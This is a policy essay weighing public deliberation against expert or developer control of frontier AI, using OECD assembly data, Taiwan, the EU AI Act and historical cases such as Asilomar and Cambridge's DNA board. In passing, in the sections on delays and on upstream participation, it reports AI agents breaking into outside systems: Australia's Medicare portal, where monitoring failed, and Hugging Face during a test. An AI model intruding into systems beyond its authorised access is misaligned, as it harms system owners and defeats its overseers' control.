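Whether public deliberation is too slow depends on how the risk of waiting compares with the improvement in the decision. Suppose a decision could remove a danger that has a probability *h* of causing serious harm in each month before the decision is made. If deliberation takes *d* months, the chance of harm during that time is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵈ, or about *h* × *d* when *h* is small. If that harm would be about as bad as making the wrong decision, deliberation is worth the wait only if it raises the chance of a right decision by more than about *h* × *d*.

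If the risk of an accident is 1% a month, a four-month assembly has to raise the chance of a right decision by about four percentage points, for example from 70% to 74%, to justify the delay. That seems achievable. At 5% a month it has to add between 18 and 19 points, which would be hard for any discussion to achieve. The required improvement is smaller if a wrong decision would be much worse than an accident during the wait. If it would be ten times as bad, perhaps because a bad law would last for decades, the assembly has to add only 0.4 points at a risk of 1% a month.

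The answer also changes if the developer suspends the risky activity while people deliberate. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something like this in 1976, when it held up some genetic research while a board of residents reviewed it. Suspending the activity reduces the risk towards zero during the delay, but people go without the benefits. Suppose that a model would bring benefits worth $100 million a month, and that releasing it wrongly would cost $10 billion. A four-month pause costs $400 million, so deliberation is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a wrong release by more than four percentage points. I chose the numbers to give the same threshold as before, but the public now risks losing some benefits instead of suffering the harm.

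Those benefits still matter. A patient who needed a new medicine in March may not be alive to take it in July. And if only one developer stops, its rivals' models remain dangerous, so *h* falls only partly.

Deliberation also delays a decision only if someone would otherwise have made it sooner. A four-month assembly held in 2026 would probably not have postponed a federal law on frontier models, because Congress was deadlocked over one. Where experts are ready to act, they could impose a provisional limit on the first day and let the public revise it later, so deliberation would add very little risk.

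The value of *h* is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody can measure it for a danger that has never happened. But a high value does not favour the present arrangement in the United States. If continuing to develop a model carried a 5% monthly risk of disaster, the obvious response would be to stop quickly, and the executives who can now make that decision have strong commercial reasons to continue. Urgency is a good reason to give someone the power to halt development at short notice, but a much weaker reason to let developers decide whether to use that power.

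### How long deliberation takes

The best records of how long public deliberation takes come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė examined 289 deliberative processes that public authorities had commissioned up to 2019, all with randomly selected members. On average, members met for 3.7 full days spread over 6.6 weeks. Organisers also spent at least five weeks preparing in nearly all the cases where preparation time was known, and 12 weeks or more in about half.

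The averages hide large differences between formats. A citizens' jury is a smaller, shorter version of a citizens' assembly. A consensus conference is a small panel, often used for new technologies, and a deliberative poll surveys a larger group's opinions before and after discussion. The lengths below come from *Models of representative deliberative processes* and the costs from *Key trends*, both by Česnulaitytė. The last column applies the illustrative test above, assuming 12 weeks of preparation and a risk of 1% a month.

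| Format | Average members | Meeting days | First to last meeting | Average cost | Improvement needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | €1.8 million | about 13 points |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | €67,000 | about 4 points |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks | no figure | about 3 points |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | less than a week | no figure | about 3 points |

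Public deliberation is too slow to decide whether to shut down a model that is currently breaking into computers. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce guidance that public deliberation is unsuitable for issues that need an immediate response and for purely technical ones. A jury would also be too slow to consider a release due next month. But it could consider a question that will still be open next year, such as how small the chance of a catastrophe must be before a company may release a model.

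An average citizens' assembly lasts 47 weeks, but most of that time falls between meetings. Its 18.8 days of meetings would fit into about four working weeks if members met every weekday. Organisers usually spread the meetings over weekends and use the gaps to find witnesses and prepare material that members have asked for, so a compressed timetable would leave less time for this work. However, the data include only six assemblies, none of which was designed for speed. Most dealt with constitutions and voting systems, on which a few extra months hardly mattered.

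The time that smaller processes take may not predict how long deliberation on national AI policy would take. According to OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*, 70% of the 148 processes recorded between 2021 and 2023 were local or regional. A national assembly on AI would probably attract more lobbying than a panel on a city's bus routes.

The expense is small for frontier developers but significant for the bodies that oversee them. An average citizens' assembly would cost about a fifth of the US government's AI testing centre's annual budget of roughly $10 million. Members also give up their time, about 1,700 days in total if ninety people each attend for 18.8 days. Organisers paid members or covered their expenses in only 57% of the OECD's cases.

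Deliberation may be a small part of the total delay. Ireland's citizens' assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. Politicians then took thirteen months to put the question to a referendum.

### Taiwan's online assembly

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's minister of digital affairs until May 2024, describes a much faster process. Fraudsters were using AI-generated likenesses of celebrities and business people to advertise fake investments on social media. The government consulted a random sample of citizens and then regulated the advertisements. Tang says this went "from broad listening to law in two months."

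The government sent 200,000 text messages to random recipients and received 1,760 valid replies, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. From these, the organisers chose a sample that matched the population by age, sex and region, and separately recruited some people who worked in digital industries. On 23 March 2024, 447 people spent an afternoon in 44 online discussion groups, on a platform that managed their speaking time. They questioned eight experts and answered a questionnaire before and after. The participants were less representative by education, since 88% had a college degree or higher.

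The law took longer than two months. The Cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May, Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reported, and legislators passed it on 12 July, according to Taiwan News. The vote came just under four months after the assembly, which is still fast for a legislature. The main act took effect on 31 July, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) was still issuing detailed rules for platforms in September.

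Tang's two months better fit a different law, the Electronic Signatures Act, which legislators amended on 30 April (Taipei Times, 2024). A second Taipei Times (2024) article, from late May, described advertisers' electronic signatures as a condition for showing advertisements online. But the government had settled on this policy before the assembly met. The Cabinet approved the amendments on 29 February, and according to a Taipei Times (2024) report from that week, Tang promised to verify digital signatures before investment advertisements could appear on Facebook, Google or Line. On 19 March, Tang told OpenAI staff that the government would require a valid digital signature for every advertisement, in a conversation published on archive.tw (2024).

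The assembly's agenda was also broader than scam advertisements. Participants discussed how large platforms should deal with false information, and whether the platforms or the government should be responsible. One conclusion in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* is that platforms should verify information to stop false and fraudulent material from spreading. The later law has a similar aim. But none of the proposals for which the ministry published levels of support concerned advertisers' signatures or platforms' liability for scams.

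Support for heavy fines on platforms whose misuse of AI damaged information integrity fell from about 90% before the discussions to 85.5% afterwards, so an ordinary poll would have produced nearly the same result. Discussion had a much larger effect on support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms, which fell from 83% to 56%.

Taiwan's assembly took place while officials were already preparing a law, so it is good evidence that deliberation need not delay legislation, but weak evidence that citizens can produce a policy from nothing in two months. Working in parallel saves time, but makes it easier to use an assembly to approve what ministers have already decided. The guidance reproduced by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė also advises against deliberation in that situation. Taiwan's subject was also an easy one, since almost nobody favours investment fraud. A proposal to slow AI development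 would divide people much more.

The Taipei Times (2025) reported that fake celebrity advertisements fell from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 a week by June 2025. The ministry attributed the fall to AI scanning, and Tang calls the problem "all but solved". However, fraudsters have kept placing scam advertisements, and Meta removed 10.9 million of them in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026).

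### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is a better example of slow lawmaking. The Commission published a policy paper in February 2020, but could not fine developers of general-purpose models under the resulting law until August 2026.

| Stage | Period | Approximate length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public consultation on the policy paper | February to June 2020 | 4 months |
| Commission drafts the law | June 2020 to April 2021 | 10 months |
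| Parliament and national governments amend and negotiate | April 2021 to December 2023 | 32 months |
| Legal editing, final votes and publication | December 2023 to August 2024 | 8 months |
| Developers of general-purpose models prepare to comply | August 2024 to August 2025 | 12 months |
| Duties apply to those developers, but without fines | August 2025 to August 2026 | 12 months |

The public consultation took four of these 78 months, or about 5%. It drew around 1,200 responses, about a third of them from individual citizens. The Commission collected more comments in 2021, but Parliament and the national governments already had the bill and could work on it at the same time. No citizens' assembly took part. Nearly all the delay came from drafting, bargaining between elected politicians, and time for companies to comply.

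A supporter of technocratic control can fairly reply that elected legislatures are part of democracy, and that these were too slow. The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them after ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the underlying models, partly to protect European developers, and the dispute threatened to stop the whole law from passing. But if parliament had passed the first draft promptly, the law would have had no specific rules for the most important systems.

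Expert bodies also delayed parts of the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their specialist committees missed the April 2025 deadline. That November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

### Delays when nobody consults the public

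Private control can also be slow. Australia learned of the OpenAI agent's break-in at its Medicare portal at least ten weeks after it happened, and at least ten days after OpenAI did. OpenAI noticed late because its monitoring failed, but the people who then knew about the break-in did not need anyone's permission to notify Australia.

Governments can also be slow when they deliberate in private. Kornbluh says that the US Commerce Department delayed acting for a year on the case of Megaspeed, a company suspected of helping to smuggle AI chips to China.

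Two cases are too few to show how quickly closed institutions usually act, and late decisions attract more attention than prompt ones. OpenAI moved quickly when it halted the rollout of a new model in September. Nobody proposes leaving incident notifications to a citizens' jury, which would certainly not have notified Australia any faster. The realistic alternative to letting OpenAI decide when to report is a legal deadline, which the public can discuss long before an incident happens.

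### Deciding in advance

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, argues that governments use emergencies to persuade citizens to stop deliberating and leave everything to the executive, and that people don't have to choose between thinking and acting fast. Her best example is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. When somebody collapses, a trained bystander can act within seconds because doctors have already spent years testing and debating the steps, and she has practised them on a dummy.

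Data protection law works similarly. European legislators debated the General Data Protection Regulation for four years, from 2012 to 2016, but the deadline they set is short. Since 2018, an organisation that discovers a serious leak of personal data has normally had to tell the regulator within 72 hours. California's 2025 law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI discovered in August, Australia would have known by 3 September at the latest, a week earlier than it did, although the rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in.

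A citizens' assembly could help set rules like these for AI. It might recommend, for example, that a developer suspend any model that breaks into an outside computer system until independent investigators have reported. The assembly would deliberate once, for four months, and developers would then apply the rule within hours of each break-in.

Setting rules in advance requires somebody to foresee the emergency. Resuscitation works as a drill because hearts stop in much the same way each time. Collingridge's commission on the motor car could have written good rules about dust, but not about problems it did not foresee. A rule about results, such as entering a computer system without permission, will cover more unforeseen events than a rule about a particular hacking technique, but someone still has to judge whether a new event falls under it. A threshold chosen for this year's models also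 may not suit next year's.

When an event occurs that no rule covers, someone needs the power to act first and explain afterwards. A legislature could delegate that power to an expert agency and put a time limit on each emergency order. But a time limit does little if the order is easy to renew. The national emergency over Iran that President Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979 lapses each year unless the president renews it, and presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years. A better safeguard would be for each order to lapse unless the legislature votes to keep it, because officials who wanted to keep their emergency powers would then have to persuade the legislature in public.

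## Earlier cases of scientists and the public deciding on dangerous research

In 1974, before any accident had happened, a group of biologists voluntarily stopped some of their experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Experts first wrote safety rules among themselves, and a panel of local residents then considered many of the same questions, so the episode allows an unusually direct comparison of expert and public judgment.

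### The scientists' moratorium and the Asilomar conference

Worry about splicing genes between species began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned in 1971. He intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist called to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts what followed. Its author ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981. By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to splice DNA from different species. Biologists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

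Paul Berg and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974. In July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or enable harmless strains to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

This moratorium is evidence against a crude version of the claim that developers can't judge their own work. Berg and his colleagues asked for a halt to research their careers depended on, when hardly anybody outside their field knew there was a problem. But some of the scientists also had money at stake. According to *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), an episode of the Science History Institute's podcast Distillations, two of the scientists behind the first DNA cloning experiments had filed for a patent on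 the method, and few people knew.

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide under what conditions the work should resume. Berg chose whom to invite. A few lawyers and 16 journalists also came, and the journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". The organisers handed out copies of the letter, but the conference never formally discussed it.

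On the fourth and last day, Berg called for a show of hands on a statement his committee had spent the night writing. Stanley Cohen, one of the pioneers of gene splicing, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against the statement, which allowed most experiments to go ahead, with tighter precautions for the riskier ones. An NIH committee adopted it the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

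The participants knew a great deal about DNA but much less about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal disease, asked one panel's members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". People who build a technology are not always experts on the harm it might do, and this applies equally to AI engineers asked about biological weapons.

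The organisers of the Asilomar conference limited the agenda to laboratory safety. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetic modification, wrote that they excluded the genetic alteration of human beings and possible abuses of the research, and concentrated "on the means, not the ends". They also excluded biological warfare, on the grounds that a 1972 treaty already covered it. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers feared an alarmist reaction. It also reports that the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty and sent scientists to the conference, was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques.

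One of the few participants who were not scientists defends the narrow agenda on practical grounds in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015). He recalls a reunion 25 years after the conference, where the consensus was that it had succeeded only because the organisers limited it to safety. That is probably right, since a four-day meeting could agree on how to contain bacteria but not on whether anyone should redesign human beings. However, the excluded questions were mostly about values, on which molecular biologists had no special authority, and the conference did not refer them to anyone else.

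Nor was this expert process especially quick. The NIH did not issue its full guidelines until June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter.

### The Cambridge review board

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether Harvard should be allowed to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research at P3, the second highest of four containment levels. Harvard had announced a public meeting about the building in the classified section of a local newspaper, without using the words "recombinant DNA" (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with the university for years, learned of the project from a newspaper story headlined "Biohazards at Harvard".

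The two hearings were noisy and ran past midnight. Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, and asked for a guarantee of zero risk. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, replied that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if one did, and complained that he had not answered.

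Other scientists sided with the mayor. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, told the council, "Whether you use this pipette or that pipette, that's a scientific issue", but argued that whether to do the research at all was a matter of social policy. Clem came to a similar view on his own. He decided he could not assess the scientific risk, so he looked at how the guidelines had been written and objected that people with an interest in the research should not also regulate it.

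Vellucci proposed a ban of at least two years on all recombinant DNA work in the city. Ptashne warned that this would stop almost every experiment in his department, including many that nobody had called dangerous. Berg and James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote to the mayor because they feared a complete ban, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. The council instead imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months, and asked for a citizens' board to study the risks.

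James Sullivan, the Cambridge city manager, explained in a letter how he chose the board's members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists. He wrote that the council was considering the issue because scientists disagreed about it, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject well and had not already made up their minds.

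The nine members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board included a nun who served on a hospital's board, a businessman who had been mayor, a structural engineer, a community activist, a former city councillor and a nurse who was also a social worker. Sullivan picked the members himself rather than at random, and some were already familiar with the subject. One was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, and the city's health commissioner chaired the board. Another member, the Tufts University academic Sheldon Krimsky, had ties to Science for the People.

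The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The average citizens' assembly in the OECD's records meets for about the same 100 hours in total, assuming five to six hours per meeting day. The board met twice a week, so it finished in under five months, less than half the average assembly's 47 weeks.

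The board's members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, under the NIH guidelines and some additional rules. They wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside their remit, so they left out many of the questions that Asilomar had also left out. They insisted that decisions about risks and benefits should not be made within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They also thought it had helped that so few of them were scientists, because nobody on the board worried about colleagues losing grants.

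The board's recommendations were advisory. The council made nearly all of them binding on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none, seven and a half months after the first hearing. Vellucci tried to add a total ban, which failed, as The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported, and then voted for the ordinance. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went further than the NIH in several ways:

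- It banned experiments more hazardous than those the NIH allowed at level P3 with weakened bacteria.
- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria that scientists had weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.
- Each institution had to test its altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether any had survived inside laboratory workers.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include technicians and at least one outsider whom the city had approved.
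- A city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

The rules also covered privately funded work, which the NIH guidelines did not. On the biology, the board's 100 hours of work led to roughly what the experts had already written. Most of what the residents added concerned who would check on the scientists and what would happen if something escaped, which researchers writing rules for themselves have the least reason to press.

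The scientists' fear of a ban was reasonable at the time but turned out to be mistaken. The mayor wanted a ban, and the council might have agreed if it had decided that summer. Careful deliberation led to a more permissive result than the hearings had suggested. The Harvard Crimson reported that Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, and George Wald, who opposed it, both praised the board afterwards.

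The restrictions still hindered some researchers. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that the ordinance forbade work that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard biologists without a P3 laboratory had to borrow space elsewhere. Harvard never used its planned laboratory for recombinant DNA, because by the time it was ready, the NIH had relaxed its guidelines enough that the work no longer required a P3 laboratory.

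### What happened to Cambridge afterwards

Cambridge and the cities around it now have the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that local rules helped. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site and considered several nearby cities with no rules on recombinant DNA. It preferred Cambridge partly because the political battle there was over, while nobody could predict what the other cities would do. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in neighbouring Somerville after 200 residents came to a meeting and the city seemed ready to ban the work. By 2024 ninety communities in the area had passed their own rules, and the industry's trade association had promoted a model ordinance that copied much of Cambridge's.

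Companies probably did not come to Cambridge mainly because of its rules. Biogen's scientific advisers wanted a laboratory close to Harvard and MIT, and companies might have come under almost any rules short of a ban. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that binding local rules did not drive the industry away. It also gives reason to doubt that developers will always resist a public role, since Biogen helped rewrite the ordinance and accepted inspections and fees. Biogen did resist an annual review of its permit, because the city could have withdrawn permission after the company had spent millions.

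Public oversight was also easy to neglect. In 1978 the Cambridge city council accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA ordinance while passing another one. The city's oversight committee had also lost so many members that it could not lawfully act. The mistake came to light in 1980, when Biogen asked about the rules, and the city passed a revised ordinance the following year. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still bans work at the highest level of containment.

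### The Atomic Energy Commission

Dahl used nuclear weapons as his test case for rule by experts, but civilian nuclear power is more like frontier AI because private companies built the plants and sold the electricity. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Elected officials had some control over it, since the president appointed its five commissioners and a committee of Congress supervised it. But a small circle of specialists made most of the decisions about safety, often in private.

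In 1956 a group of companies applied to the US Atomic Energy Commission to build a new type of nuclear reactor near Detroit. The Commission's safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The Commission withheld their report and granted the construction permit anyway. Trade unions sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Five years later part of the reactor's fuel melted, although nobody was hurt.

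The Commission was also secretive about its estimates of the harm an accident could do. A study published in 1957 estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor would kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s an update that considered bigger reactors raised the figure to as many as 45,000. The Commission withheld the update until 1973, when it released the papers under pressure from critics using the freedom of information law. In 1972 it had opened hearings on the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor if a pipe broke. The hearings lasted more than a year and revealed that some of the Commission's own experts doubted whether the systems would work. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote the industry.

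The commissioners may have been roughly right about the physical danger. The figure of 45,000 deaths described an extremely unlikely accident, and as far as anyone knows, radiation from an accident at an American commercial plant has never killed a member of the public. But outsiders could not tell whether the scenarios the Commission was hiding were likely. Making decisions in private also saved little time, because the arguments the Commission had avoided in the 1950s came up later in court and at the hearings.

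Rising costs, slower growth in demand for electricity and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused much of the decline of American nuclear power, so secrecy alone does not explain it. Polls in the mid-1970s still found majorities in favour of building more plants, and the accident happened under the new regulator. The Commission had lost the confidence of environmental groups, some judges and much of Congress well before it lost that of most voters. It was abolished largely because its two jobs conflicted. A company that sells a model and also decides whether the model is safe has a stronger form of the same conflict.

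### GM crops in Britain

Public involvement does not always end in permission. In June 2003 the British government launched "GM Nation?", a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An independent board ran the debate through local meetings, a website and a questionnaire, which more than 17,000 people had returned by 11 July, according to Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament. In September the board reported that people were generally uneasy about GM crops and unconvinced of their benefits, according to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003).

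The debate's main weakness was that anybody could take part, so people with strong opinions were more likely to. A separate team of evaluators surveyed the population and found 36% opposed, 13% in support and 39% undecided. One of the evaluators, Nick Pidgeon, said outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings indicated, though the concern about risks was real (reprinted in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*). A committee of MPs called the debate "an opportunity missed" and said it had too little money.

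The government's large field trials found that two GM crops were worse for wildlife than ordinary ones and that a GM maize was better. Ministers turned down the first two and, in March 2004, approved the maize in principle, with conditions, so their decision followed the trial results more closely than the public debate. Bayer, which made the maize, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic. Campaigners could call this a victory for public opinion, and supporters of the technology could say that a self-selected crowd had helped to kill a useful crop, but neither account fits very well with how ministers decided.

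### Harvard's cancelled geoengineering test

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) is a clearer case of public opposition stopping research. Two Harvard professors, David Keith and Frank Keutsch, wanted to release a small amount of particles from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how they behaved. The results would help show whether particles could reflect enough sunlight to cool the planet. Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee in 2019. The team planned a first flight from northern Sweden in June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing any particles.

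In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, objected in a letter that the heads of three Swedish environmental groups also signed. Within about six weeks the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. The advisory committee promised to consult people in Sweden before making a recommendation. Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) says that the consultation never happened, and that the committee and the researchers had struggled over which of them should lead it. Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024, ten years after the professors conceived it.

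The cancellation was a failure for people who wanted the data. The flight was about as dangerous as a weather balloon, and a few organisations stopped it without anyone finding out what most Swedes, or most Saami, thought. The cancellation may also have discouraged researchers from being open. Keith told the New York Times in 2024 that he would not be as open if he tried again. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, had released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission. Openness makes the world less safe if it gets careful researchers stopped while careless ones carry on.

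The Saami Council welcomed the cancellation, and ETC Group's *Another defeat for solar geoengineering* (2024) called it "a victory for civil society". The opponents worried less about the balloon than about where the research would lead. Even a small, harmless experiment can bring closer a technology that would alter the weather of people who never agreed to it, and that technology will be harder to refuse once governments and companies have invested in it. This is an argument for upstream participation, and showing that the first flight would be safe doesn't answer it.

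Whether SCoPEx failed therefore depends partly on whether one thinks research into cooling the planet should happen at all, a question nobody had put to the public. The case provides little evidence about deliberation, since none took place. Members of the advisory committee argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that standard rules, set in advance, could reduce the tension. Their committee was still working out its role when the objections arrived, unlike Cambridge's board, which had a defined question and a council waiting for its answer.

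### The limits of historical cases

Historians remember the Cambridge case because it was dramatic and ended well. Nine American cities and towns had considered limiting or banning recombinant DNA research by 1979, and a fair test of public participation would compare all of them, along with the places where nobody asked the public. Four or five famous cases can show what is possible, such as nine residents mastering a technical dispute in five months, but not how often it happens.

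Hindsight also distorts how we judge each case. The disasters that biologists feared in 1974 never came, which makes the moratorium look excessive and Cambridge's decision to allow the research look wise. Fredrickson argues that neither the absence of disasters nor the later medical benefits should count in judging Asilomar, because nobody there could have known of them. The Cambridge board should be judged the same way. Its members reasoned carefully from the information they had, but the precautions they added were never tested against a dangerous organism.

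AI is also harder to govern than recombinant DNA was in 1976. Universities then did most of the research with federal money, and the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. The biologists could pause for seven months without losing customers to rivals. A city could regulate the danger because it would come from a particular building that an inspector could visit, but a model trained in one city can cause harm anywhere. When companies later took up gene splicing, they needed local permits and bank loans for their laboratories, which gave towns leverage that few towns have over a frontier AI developer.

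Biologists could also test who was right about the risk. Within a few years they had tried some of the feared experiments in a maximum-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and the results were reassuring enough for the NIH to loosen its guidelines. No such test exists for the danger of losing control of a much more capable AI, so a citizens' board might have to set rules while experts still disagreed about the risk.

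## What AI researchers and the public say in surveys about a public role

The organisers of Asilomar kept the public out of their discussions, while Biogen later accepted city inspectors. AI researchers might likewise resist a public role or accept one, and surveys are the simplest way to find out. Pollsters have asked the public many questions about AI, but seldom whether they want to take part in decisions about it.

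### The University College London survey

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from University College London (UCL). For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the analysis covers 4,260 responses. Of these researchers, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or government.

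*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the first report on the survey, finds that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public and that they want the public involved "downstream, not upstream". Both findings are relevant to whether developers would resist a public role.

The deficit model is the belief that public worry about a technology comes mainly from ignorance. Researchers in universities, firms and the public sector agreed in similar numbers that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Both statements could well be true, but the deficit model goes further and predicts that people would worry less if they learned more.

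That prediction has held only weakly for science in general. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were only slightly more favourable towards it. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave AI researchers a list of possible harms, their top three were the same as the British public's: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. This suggests that ignorance doesn't cause most of the worry about AI, since researchers would then have little of it. Researchers and the public disagreed much more about the benefits. The figures for the public come from separate British surveys in 2023, so the comparison is rough.

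| Opinion | AI researchers | UK public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |
| Companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47% in universities, 43% in industry | 37% |

The survey also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 200 researchers (5.4%) named public misunderstanding of AI, while only about four (0.1%) named the lack of public involvement in governing it. The second figure suggests that hardly any researchers were thinking about public participation. It does not show opposition, because a researcher could strongly support citizens' assemblies and still worry more about fake news.

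### Upstream and downstream participation

Upstream participation concerns what developers build, and downstream participation concerns how people use it. For example, patients take part downstream when they help a hospital decide whether a doctor must check each result from a system that reads medical scans. They take part upstream when they help decide, years earlier, whether the company developing the system should build a replacement for radiologists or a tool for them. The 2004 pamphlet *See-through Science*, by James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis, popularised the idea of moving public engagement upstream.

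Researchers have a reasonable case for preferring a downstream public role. A patient knows what it is like to receive a wrong diagnosis, but not which research programme is most likely to prevent one. As Collingridge pointed out, nobody knows what harm a new technology will do, so early public discussion would often be about guesses.

But downstream participation comes after the developer has made most of the choices, and people can't ask a hospital to use a system that nobody built. It also doesn't address dangers that arise before there is a product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so rules about how customers may use a model would not have prevented the break-in.

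A majority of the researchers agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. If they want neither companies nor the public to set the agenda, many may want to set it themselves or leave it to the public bodies that fund research.

Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, since the researchers could more easily have blamed users. The result is encouraging for supporters of stricter liability laws, but researchers can accept responsibility for a system's effects without wanting the public to share in decisions about it.

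Researchers in firms were more likely than other respondents to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This is the survey's closest measure of developers' opinions, and it suggests resistance to a public role. However, the firms included companies of every kind, and frontier developers could have employed only a fraction of these researchers.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 people, about 5% of those invited, finished it, and the analysis uses answers from about 4% of those invited. If two thirds of the people in the analysis agreed with a statement but only 40% of the other invitees would have, the true figure for everyone invited would be about 41%.

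O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are unlikely to be typical. Researchers who care about responsibility and public debate were probably more willing to answer a survey on those topics. If so, AI researchers as a whole are less keen on public involvement than the survey suggests.

### Other surveys of experts

In 2025, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a survey comparing the views of 2,352 AI scientists with those of the public. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, 21% of the scientists were simply positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public. But the largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, as did 21% of the public. This is further evidence against the deficit model, because the people who know most about AI are often worried about it too.

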